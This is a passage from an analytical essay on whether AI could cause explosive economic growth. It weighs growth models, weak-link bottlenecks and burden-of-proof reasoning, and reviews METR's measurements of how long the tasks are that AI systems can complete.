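In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), economist Samuel Hammond imagines people uploading their minds to a virtual world where anyone can own 1,000 cars for the price of the electricity. Production of physical goods would collapse, so measured output could fall while people felt richer than ever. Hammond struggles to imagine growth staying at 30% a year, but he still expects AI to sharply accelerate scientific and technological progress.

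AI could also transform the world by damaging it. Jones points out that someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The attacker wouldn't have to wait for AI to spread through the whole economy, so the risks may arrive before the large economic gains.

If AI has a 10% chance of transforming the world in one of these ways when growth doesn't accelerate, the 12% from the middle case becomes:

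0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20

The second term adds eight percentage points, which someone who thought only about growth would miss. So a skeptic who is certain that 2% growth will continue has ruled out only some of the futures in which AI is transformative.

### The other candidates

In 2020, a user of the forum LessWrong asked which technologies other than AGI could accelerate world economic growth to at least 9% a year (*What technologies could cause world GDP doubling times to be <8 years?*). The user's suggestions included cheap energy from solar panels or fusion, cheap resources from asteroids or the seabed, robots, self-driving cars and 3D printing. None seemed big enough to the user, because energy and materials had become far cheaper in the United States over 200 years while growth rates had hardly changed.

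Many of these technologies would make the economy larger without making it grow faster in the long run. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Productivity grew faster while people were switching to electric light. Once nearly everyone had it, the effect on growth faded, though output per hour stayed permanently higher. They contrast the light bulb with two kinds of invention whose effects on growth last longer. One kind, like the dynamo, makes many other inventions possible, and the other, like the microscope, improves research.

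Fusion power would probably be more like the light bulb. If it made the world economy 50% larger over 25 years, growth would be about 1.6 percentage points higher during that time, still far below 9%, and would then return to its old rate.

Better management has the same limitation. One answer on LessWrong cites a study in India in which firms raised their productivity by 17% within a year of improving their management. If every firm in the world could do this, the gain would equal less than two years of growth at 9%. Another commenter estimates that finding productive work for everyone could bring three to six years of fast growth, after which everyone would already have such work.

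Growth also depends on how quickly people adopt a technology. If every company had gone from no computers to 2020's technology in a single year, growth that year would have been extremely fast. The change took decades, so American productivity growth rose only modestly in the 1990s.

Population growth is a more serious candidate, because people are the source of ideas in Jones's theory. One commenter suggests cloning, since a population that grew by 9% a year would add roughly that much to output growth. But output per person would rise much more slowly, and clones would need about twenty years of childhood and education before they could do research. An ordinary population boom looks unlikely, because fertility is falling almost everywhere.

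Biological enhancement would improve researchers instead of adding more of them. Commenters suggest embryo selection, or drugs that make people more intelligent and focused. In Jones's model, with β at 3, doubling what every researcher can do would speed up growth for a while, but the stock of ideas would eventually be only 26% larger than it would have been otherwise. Even a tenfold improvement would make it only slightly more than twice as large. Growth would stay high only if the enhancements kept getting better, and each new generation of selected embryos would take decades to grow up.

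Advanced nanotechnology could have a much bigger effect. Tiny machines would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves, so they could multiply for as long as they had energy and materials. The LessWrong user agreed that this could push growth above 9%, but thought somebody would first use it to build enormous amounts of cheap computing power and create AGI. A commenter recalled that Hanson's guess for the next big jump was fully automated manufacturing, including the construction of new factories. This too may depend on AI, since something would have to replace the engineers, managers and repair crews.

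The strongest rival to AI is probably brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. People could copy an emulated researcher like any other program, so the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of computers. Brain emulation is a rival only if simulated people don't count as AI. If they do, AI's share of the 20% goes up without any new evidence about the future.

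Paul Christiano expects the next acceleration in growth to come from many improvements that build on one another, as he thinks past ones did, rather than from a single cause. Computers could take over cognitive work this century, just as engines took over mechanical work from people and animals during the Industrial Revolution. This might happen through many specialized programs without anyone building AGI.

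Christiano also thinks that doublings of the growth rate are more common than the steady American record suggests. British income per person grew by 0.4% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1% from 1850 to 1900, 0.8% from 1900 to 1950 and 2.4% from 1950 to 2000. He concedes that the last figure may partly reflect recovery from a very bad half-century. He also has to explain why computers have been taking over cognitive work for seventy years without speeding up growth.

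If he is right, people may never agree on whether AI caused the next acceleration. The LessWrong user's explanation of the industrial acceleration includes engines, international trade, mass production, and scientific and capitalist institutions. AI might likewise be one cause alongside cheaper energy and better robots, and whether to call it the main cause would partly be a matter of judgment.

### The feedback loop that singles out AI

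Brain emulation could do more for growth than fusion because extra output could fund more researchers. This mechanism is central to the case for AI in Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In the past, ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of this loop to around 1880, when extra output stopped leading to more people in the richest countries.

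AI that can replace human workers would restore the link from output to ideas. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and those ideas would raise output again. Because the old loop made growth accelerate, Davidson expects the new one to do so too.

Karnofsky makes a similar argument with a thought experiment called "The Duplicator", after a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. The machine instantly copies a person, so society could make more of its best researchers whenever it could afford to support them. If society started with 10 million researchers, slightly more than the world had by Jones's count, and doubled them every year, it would have more than a billion after seven years.

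The Duplicator isn't AI, and nobody expects to build one. Karnofsky uses it because he thinks advanced AI or digital people would have the same effect. The thought experiment therefore supports any technology that can multiply minds cheaply, and singling out AI requires separate evidence. Some evidence does favor AI, since companies already sell AI systems that do part of a researcher's job, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

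### How strong the loop has to be

A feedback loop can continue without accelerating. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work out what would make growth accelerate. In their model, output depends on the stocks of ideas and machines, with AI workers counted as machines.

If everything that output can buy doubles, including machines and AI workers, the economy produces 2^k times as much. The exponent k is 1 if a second identical factory, with its own AI workers, produces as much as the first, and lower if the factories have to compete for scarce land or energy.

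Doubling the effort that goes into research also raises productivity, though by much less than double, because ideas get harder to find. Using the estimates of Bloom and colleagues for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu put the eventual gain at 2^0.32, or about 25%. Together:

output after doubling ÷ output before = 2^(k + 0.32)

Growth accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles output, which requires k to be above 0.68. If k is 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5, which is more than enough to double the inputs again. If k is 0.6, output is multiplied by only 1.9, and the loop gradually weakens.

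Under the same formula, growth isn't exploding now because output can buy more machines but not more people. Erdil and Besiroglu give labor a weight of 0.7 in production, which leaves 0.3 for machines, so k is only 0.3. Doubling the machines and the research effort then raises output by about 54%, far short of doubling it.

Their second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. They estimate that about $15,000 of computer hardware could run an AI system that did one person's work, if its software were as efficient as the human brain. An average American worker produces far more than $15,000 of output in a year, so each AI worker's output could soon pay for more AI workers. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves and invests about 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. If the hardware cost $50,000 per worker, the economy would have to invest about 46% to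 grow that fast, so the conclusion depends heavily on the price.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they warn against being confident in that estimate.

All of this support comes from growth theory and beliefs about what AI will be able to do. The long-run growth record provides some evidence for the theory, but the premodern figures are too poor for a proper test. Davidson also finds that models designed to explain the recent period of steady growth typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Someone with no growth data from before 1900 could therefore make much the same case for AI.

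### The knife-edge criticism

Hammond thinks these models produce explosive growth because of how economists build them. In the simplest version, doubling capital multiplies output by 2^α. If α is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates without limit. The value of α is uncertain, and a tiny change in it completely changes the model's prediction. Hammond calls the explosion a "trivial consequence" of this.

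The long-run outcome does change completely at 1, but explosive growth doesn't require an exact value. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, any k above 0.68 is enough. Steady growth does require an exact balance, so a skeptic who dislikes knife edges should also be uncomfortable with forecasting steady growth.

Hammond's doubts about the 0.32 are harder to answer. The estimate comes from decades in which people did the research, and he expects the return to extra research to fall towards zero as AI researchers become abundant, barring a major technological breakthrough. He compares them to guest workers in Qatar, where employers can hire so many people that one more adds very little. If the 0.32 fell to zero, growth could accelerate only if k were above 1. If k were exactly 1, growth could still be very fast, but it wouldn't keep speeding up.

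He also doubts that gains in one business add up to gains for the whole economy. A pizzeria might reinvest its profits and keep getting more productive until its customers get tired of pizza and want hamburgers. Its discoveries about pizza won't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. This is a good reason to expect the loop to be weaker than a model with a single kind of output implies, though AI could presumably do research in other industries too.

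Hammond expects AI to bring a series of S-curves, which together would raise growth dramatically for a while before it settled down. He could be right, but his forecast also depends on the returns to ideas, which are unknown. He quotes Jones's remark that economists have done remarkably little to measure them, and nobody has been able to measure them for an economy in which AI does the research.

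### Weak links

The loop also assumes that AI can do nearly everything. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine what happens if AI can do some tasks perfectly and others not at all. They call the tasks it can't do "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals had become brittle in the cold, and better engines or computers wouldn't have saved it.

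How much the weak links matter depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one can't make up for having none of another. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks currently account for a share s of the economy. If nothing else changes:

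output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1, and unlimited free software multiplies output by 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, an increase of only 2%.

In another of Jones's illustrations, which Conversable Economist reports, AI replaces all cognitive labor, and this amounts to half of the economy's inputs. Output rises by 19%. The formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2, but other values of σ give very different results:

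| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.2) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 | 8,000 |

The formula applies to any technology. If energy made up 8% of the economy's costs and fusion made it free, output would rise by about 9% with σ at 0.5. For AI, the choice of σ can matter more than the amount of automation. Replacing half of all inputs could add 19% to output or multiply it by eight, depending on σ.

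Weak links could hold back research too. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI did 95% of a scientist's tasks, the remaining 5% could still limit how fast discoveries came, which would slow Davidson's loop.

### Slowing the explosion or preventing it

The table's figures cover a single round of automation. Over time, machines take over more tasks, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the long-run outcome depends on whether any tasks are left for people.

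Suppose machines never learn to do 5% of tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom. If people get better at those tasks by 0.5% a year, economic growth eventually slows to that rate. But growth explodes if machines eventually do everything.

These futures could look the same for a long time. When Jones and Tonetti assume automation continues as it has in the past, the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth stayed at its initial rate. In their other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. So essential tasks that machines can't yet do can delay an explosion by decades, but they prevent it only if machines can never do some of them.

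The exact numbers are less reliable than this general result. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper had income 19% higher in 2060, not 13%. They describe one of their measurements as "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over. They find that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across US private business. If automation happened at half the rate in ChatGPT's estimates, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

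Their model has a knife edge of its own. When the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ, and on population growth, n:

long-run growth of income per person = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

If the population grows by 1% a year and Φ is 0.9, income eventually grows by 9% a year. At 0.95, the estimate based on past automation, it grows by 19%. At 1 or above, growth explodes. This sensitivity to Φ matters less this century, because the economy approaches the 19% rate slowly, but it is another reason not to treat the skeptic's model as proof that growth will stay ordinary.

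Jones doesn't treat it that way either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios just for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then.

### Whether AI will fix its own bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) thinks Jones and Tonetti measured past automation sensibly but their model contains little specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines in general. But the task that holds back everything else is often the most profitable one to fix, so companies would concentrate their research on it.

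This is a reasonable criticism, but wanting to remove a bottleneck doesn't guarantee removing it quickly. Companies have had strong reasons to automate driving, yet Jones uses self-driving cars as his example of slow change, more than twenty years after the US military's 2005 DARPA race for them.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labor that would grow as companies invested in it. This could relieve the main constraint on growth, the slowly growing human workforce, but only if digital workers could do the tasks that people still do. The two sides disagree about whether they could.

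Coey also suggests changes to how the model treats research. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also bases the productivity of research on past data, whereas AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them, and he doesn't estimate how much they would raise growth.

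In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor accepts more of the model but disputes the dates. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, whereas Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by then. The blogger takes Jones's slow scenario to imply that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later, and attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to this difference.

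The blogger argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labor. That goes too far, because anything the economy can't quickly get more of can also be a weak link. The blogger also expects limits on energy to hold growth back after 2030. If robots can do every job but power stations take years to build, growth will depend on how well the economy can manage with less power.

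Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts' forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Even if they all knew the year in which AI would match the best human researchers, many would still disagree about how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

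## How much the anomaly changes the burden of proof

A skeptic can accept that the last two centuries were extraordinary and still ask how much this should change her mind about AI. Karnofsky treats this as a question about the burden of proof, but that phrase has two meanings, which can easily diverge.

### Evidence and argument

A claim's *evidential burden* is the strength of evidence it needs, and the *dialectical burden* is the job of arguing for it. If you tell a friend that a restaurant has closed, you have to explain how you know, but "I walked past it this morning" is enough. Someone who privately suspects a neighbor of being a spy doesn't have to argue for it unless he makes an accusation, but he needs very good evidence to be justified in believing it.

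Aijaz and co-authors draw the same distinction, though they call the evidential burden "attitudinal". They argue that making one side argue its case often helps even when people want only the truth. But they think holding one side's beliefs to a higher standard makes sense only when people have some further purpose, such as deciding what to do. A criminal court, for example, demands proof beyond reasonable doubt because jailing an innocent person is so bad, while a historian studying the same crime can simply say which story is more probable.

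If this is right, a skeptic can't demand stronger evidence for AI forecasts merely because they predict a big change. She needs a reason to think big changes are rare, and her low prior is supposed to summarize that reason. The growth record is evidence about how rare they are.

Ted Sanders, one of the skeptics in a long debate about AI risk, suggests that the burden of argument falls on the people who are worried. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that kills everyone, so a skeptic can point to the historical record, while anyone who expects a departure from it has to explain why the future will be different. But Sanders doesn't dismiss advanced AI. A paper he co-wrote estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043, and a 41% chance by 2100. Getting from 41% to Karnofsky's two-thirds takes a Bayes factor of just under 3, so a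 forecaster could have the burden of argument without needing very strong evidence to meet it.

Whether explosive growth would be a departure from the past also depends on how one describes the past, since it would continue the pattern on Roodman's curve. No invention exists until someone builds it, so AGI's absence today is weak evidence about whether it will exist in 2100.

### Extraordinary claims

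The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing such things as levitation, alien visitors and razor blades staying sharper inside pyramids. In the same passage, he wrote that whoever makes a proposal should bear the burden of proof. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and traces the principle to the Enlightenment debate about miracles.

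In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that we should believe testimony of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. To put this in terms of odds, suppose an event has a prior probability of one in a million, and a witness would falsely report it once in every 1,000 occasions on which it didn't happen. The report then has a Bayes factor of at most 1,000, which raises the odds that the event happened to at most about 1 to 1,000. The event becomes more likely than not only if false reports are rarer than the event itself.

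But as with MacAskill's shuffled cards, a low probability alone doesn't make a claim hard to believe. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), imagines an urn of a million balls, one white and the rest black. Drawing the white ball would be extraordinary. If the balls were numbered instead, drawing number 475,813 would be just as improbable, but it would seem ordinary.

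Suppose a ball is drawn from a million, only one of which is white, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. If he says the ball was white, the Bayes factor is only 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the chance that he is right is about 1 in 110,000. If the balls are instead numbered and he says the number was 475,813, the chance that he is right is 90%, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999,999 wrong numbers and was very unlikely to name that one.

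The strength of a report as evidence therefore depends on how easily a mistake could have produced it. Forecasts of transformative AI are closer to the report of the white ball, because an overexcited technologist would make much the same forecast as a well-informed one. That many people expect AI to transform the world is therefore weak evidence that it will, and the case has to rest mostly on their reasons.

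Deming wants to call far fewer claims "extraordinary." He thinks a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations made in exactly the same circumstances contradict it. People had seen countless heavy objects fall, but this was no evidence against airplanes, because stones don't have engines or wings. By his rule, changing a single part of an experiment makes all the earlier failures irrelevant.

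Deming's rule would set the forecaster's burden of proof too low. No past economy has had AI that could do most research, so under this rule nothing in economic history would count against an explosion. By the same rule, past failures of perpetual motion machines would not count against a new design, since each new design differs in some way from the earlier ones. Similar cases are still evidence, though the less similar they are, the weaker the evidence.

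Hume has a better example, about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince reasoned well, because ice was unlike anything he had seen. But the prince had never seen water in a cold climate, so he couldn't be sure what would happen to it there. Milder weather would have given him little evidence, since water doesn't gradually harden as it cools.

The skeptic who relies on 150 years of steady growth is in a similar position to Hume's prince, because she has no experience of an economy in which machines do the research. Hume still thought the prince was entitled to "pretty strong testimony". The skeptic can likewise ask for good evidence, but her experience doesn't justify certainty.

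### From a starting probability to two-thirds

The evidential burden depends on where a person starts and how confident she is supposed to become. These are the Bayes factors she needs:

| Starting probability | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 198 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 38 |
| 20% | Already above it | 4 | 8 |

Karnofsky's essay contains both the highest and the lowest of these starting points: 20% is the chance of AGI by 2100, and 1 in 1,000 is the chance that a given century is the most important one. Someone who mistakenly applies the 1 in 1,000 to transformative AI makes the factor needed about 250 times larger. Karnofsky adds in a footnote that the starting probability for transformative AI could be higher than 20%, because AI might transform the world without being fully general. A higher starting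 probability would bring the factor needed below 8.

MacAskill's barely significant trial had a Bayes factor of about 3. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength have a combined factor of 9, enough to raise a probability from 20% to two-thirds. Reaching two-thirds from 1 in 1,000 takes seven such pieces. Independent evidence is hard to find, though. If several reports rely on the same growth figures or the same theory, multiplying their Bayes factors together overstates the evidence.

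By contrast, each added step in a chain of reasoning makes the conclusion less likely, because any step can fail. Laplace imagines a story that passes through twenty people, each with a 9 in 10 chance of repeating it correctly. The chance that it survives intact is less than 1 in 8. The argument from growth to AI is also a chain, with four steps: growth has to change again, the change has to come by 2100, it has to be an acceleration, and AI has to cause it. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole chain would have a 24% chance.

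### Widening the range

The growth record is mostly evidence about whether growth will change again, and it provides little evidence about whether growth would speed up or slow down. Suppose a skeptic has considered only the economy since 1950. For the period to 2100, she gives steady growth a 90% chance, a slowdown 7% and an acceleration 3%.

She then studies the long record and decides that it is three times as probable if growth regimes change as if they persist. A fade and an acceleration are both changes, so she multiplies each of them by three:

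- steady growth: 90 × 1 = 90
- a fade: 7 × 3 = 21
- an acceleration: 3 × 3 = 9

The total is now 120. Dividing by it gives 75% for steady growth, 17.5% for a fade and 7.5% for an acceleration.

Her probability of an acceleration is now two and a half times what it was. To become two-thirds confident of one, she needs further evidence with a Bayes factor of about 25, down from 65, which is a real reduction in the burden of proof. But the odds still favor a fade over an acceleration by 7 to 3, as they did when she started.

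The factor of 3 is only an illustration, and nobody can calculate the true value. It shouldn't be enormous. The industrial change is well documented, but the record also contains thousands of years in which growth changed very little, and the last 150 years are what you would expect to see if regimes persist. Even much stronger evidence of change would have a limited effect on the chance of an acceleration:

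| How many times more probable the record is if regimes change | Steady growth | Fade | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 75% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| No limit | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Even if the skeptic became certain that growth would change, she would give an acceleration only a 30% chance. No amount of evidence that growth regimes are temporary can raise her estimate above that, and AI would be only one possible cause of an acceleration. To raise it further, she needs evidence that is more likely to appear before an acceleration than before a fade.

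### Telling an acceleration from a fade

Fisher and Severini suggest comparing how fast new innovations and new bottlenecks appear. If bottlenecks grow faster, the economy stagnates, but if innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and progress speeds up. Steady growth requires the two to stay roughly in balance. The comparison helps picture the disagreement, but nobody has a good way to count either innovations or bottlenecks.

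Evidence that research is yielding less does not by itself show that growth will fade. Thorstad cites a study in which a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites figures for farming in rich countries, where research spending rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. A person who expects growth to fade would predict both trends, but someone who expects AI to cause a growth explosion can accept them too, because they favor a fade only if people, rather than AI, keep doing the research.

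Fitting a curve to past growth doesn't settle the matter either. In 2005 Theodore Modis, the physicist who suspects that world growth has already peaked, fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet and the share is still rising. Modis had called his forecast only notional, but it illustrates how hard it is to tell from the early part of a curve where the top will be.

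Evidence about the link between output and ideas would be more useful. Suppose that machines took over most drug research and the cost of discovering a drug then fell year after year. Suppose also that this was four times as likely if growth was about to accelerate as if it was about to fade or continue steadily. The skeptic's probability of an acceleration would rise from 7.5% to about 24%, and her probability of a fade would fall to about 14%. This one finding would move her further towards an acceleration than the whole of economic history did, because it would be evidence about the direction of the change.

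### What a confident denial needs

Some skeptics are more confident than the one in the example. If someone gives steady growth a 99.9% chance, evidence that favors change by a factor of 3 lowers this only to 99.7%. She can update correctly on Karnofsky's chart and still be almost certain that growth will stay steady.

The chart is a bigger problem for her if she has to explain where the 99.9% came from. If she assumed that growth had always been a few percent a year, she was wrong and has lost her reason for being so sure about the future. If she relied on the last 150 years, that record is too short to support so much confidence.

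A good explanation of a pattern can justify more confidence that it will continue than the track record alone. Laplace calculated that, after 5,000 years of sunrises, the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow are 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what causes day and night and can see that nothing is about to interfere. A skeptic who understood the causes of 2% growth that well could reasonably be almost certain that it would continue, but economists don't understand them nearly that well.

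So a confident denial now needs an argument. A skeptic might say, for example, that some essential tasks will always require people, and others can examine that claim. Karnofsky accepts that some readers will simply feel that his forecasts are too wild, and none of his replies addresses that intuition. It might reflect real experience of failed predictions, and a skeptic may be right to give it some weight, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree with her.

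The forecaster has a burden of proof too, and it grows with confidence. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it probably will. Only the first group has to be certain of every step in the argument. Karnofsky's two-thirds estimate is modest by this standard, but it's still far higher than the growth record could justify. After seeing the record, the skeptic in the example still thinks steady growth is by far the most likely outcome, followed by a fade.

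The change in her estimate might still affect what she does. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion if growth accelerated. It is worth buying if the chance of an acceleration is above 5%. She should therefore turn it down at 3% and buy it at 7.5%, even though she thinks an acceleration is unlikely in both cases.

### The skeptic who already knew the history

Nearly everyone who argues about AI has heard of the Industrial Revolution. A skeptic could therefore say that her 3% already takes the history into account, and that multiplying it by three would count the same evidence twice. If she did arrive at 3% that way, she is right, and Karnofsky's chart gives her no reason to change it.

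She can check whether her numbers make sense by running the calculation backwards. If her estimates of 90% for steady growth, 7% for a fade and 3% for an acceleration already include a factor of 3 in favor of change, then without the long record they would have been about 96.4%, 2.5% and 1.1%. She can then ask whether those would have been sensible starting estimates. If 1.1% seems much too low for someone who knew nothing about growth before 1950, then 3% is probably too low for someone who knows that history.

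People can also know a fact without having worked out what it implies. Someone may remember the Industrial Revolution from school and still picture the economy as having always grown slowly and steadily. Strict probability theory assumes a perfect reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what she knows, but real people often miss some. When they notice one, they should change their estimates even though they have learned no new facts about the world.

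The same objection applies to the forecaster. Some of the higher starting probabilities come from measuring time in doublings of the economy or giving more weight to years of fast growth, and those methods already use the long record. A forecaster who starts from one of these probabilities can't then cite the unusual history of growth as a reason to raise it further. The order in which she considers the last 150 years and the last 10,000 shouldn't change her final estimate.

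The chart should therefore have the most effect on people who have never thought much about growth before 1950, and very little on an economic historian. But a historian who gave an acceleration a 0.1% chance would still need to explain to others how that history led her to such a low number.

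## How much the starting probability matters given direct evidence about AI

A starting probability matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose a skeptic gives transformative AI a 1% chance, a forecaster gives it 20%, and both then see evidence with a Bayes factor of 200. The skeptic moves to 67% and the forecaster to 98%, so both now expect it. If the Bayes factor were only 2, they would move to 2% and 33%, and the forecaster's probability would still be more than 16 times the skeptic's.

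When Karnofsky wrote in 2021, much of the evidence about when AI might do research was indirect, such as comparisons between computers and brains. Five years later, people can measure how well AI systems do long tasks, how much customers pay for the systems, and whether the economy has become more productive.

### Schubert and Bouchard

The writer Stefan Schubert argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) that skepticism about AI used to be the cautious position but no longer is. People who prefer clear trends to long chains of argument had good reason to distrust the early forecasts. Even Cotra's estimate from brain-sized models, with a median date of around 2052, could move by decades depending on whether one compared training an AI to a human lifetime of learning or to all of evolution.

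Schubert thinks there are now better trends to follow. AI systems can do increasingly long tasks, and people are paying more for these systems. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and he thinks people who expect such a slowdown "have the burden of proof". He doesn't rule one out, since technical obstacles or political intervention could delay progress.

Yarrow Bouchard replied in the comments that the same revenue growth could come from an investment bubble, or from useful products that never lead to AGI. Extending a car's acceleration indefinitely would imply that it eventually passes the speed of light, which we reject because we know what limits a car. Bouchard calls extending a trend without explaining its cause "mysticism", and argues that future AI revenue depends on the technology, which we can't judge from a revenue chart.

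Bouchard is right that evidence has little force when both sides would have predicted it. But the same demand for a cause also applies to skeptics who rely on 150 years of steady growth, because economists can't fully explain that trend either. Bouchard also points out that nobody can get rich by extrapolating stock prices, but those are a special case because investors who spot a trend trade on it until it disappears. Nothing like that stopped chip density from doubling every two years for decades.

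A trend can be a good guide to the next year or two even if nobody fully understands its cause. Knowing the cause matters more for longer forecasts, because it helps people judge when the trend will stop.

### How long a task AI can do

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives an even chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

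Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, she forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five hours for a model released ten weeks earlier, and she thought her forecast was much too low. In May, Schubert put the doubling time at three months.

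The individual horizon estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, said "extremely noisy" was meant literally. METR (2026) also found that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

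Equal steps on the chart aren't always equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

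The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, including attempts in which people failed. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

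An error in the level of the time horizons has little effect on forecasts when growth is this fast. Growing from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (about 170 hours of work) takes just under four doublings. This would take about a year if each doubling takes three months, or about two years at the older pace. If every horizon were 2.3 times too high, reaching a month would take 1.2 more doublings, adding four to eight months.

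Whether the tasks resemble ordinary jobs matters more. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the result. Real work often depends on knowing the people and the project, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire. Its researchers also found that AI did much worse when they judged the whole piece of work instead of using automatic scoring. The trend has survived reanalysis and long software tasks are valuable work, so a critic Bouchard cites goes too far in thinking the chart should not change anyone's mind at all. But a month-long software task is still a poor stand-in for a month of managing a hospital.

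### Checkable tasks and research judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

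These results suggest part of the causal explanation Bouchard asks for. Companies train models by rewarding them for success, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer. That helps explain why AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and coding, and why it is weaker at choosing a research direction, where success may take years to recognize. If this is the main cause, the trend should continue for tasks a computer can check but may not extend to the rest of research.

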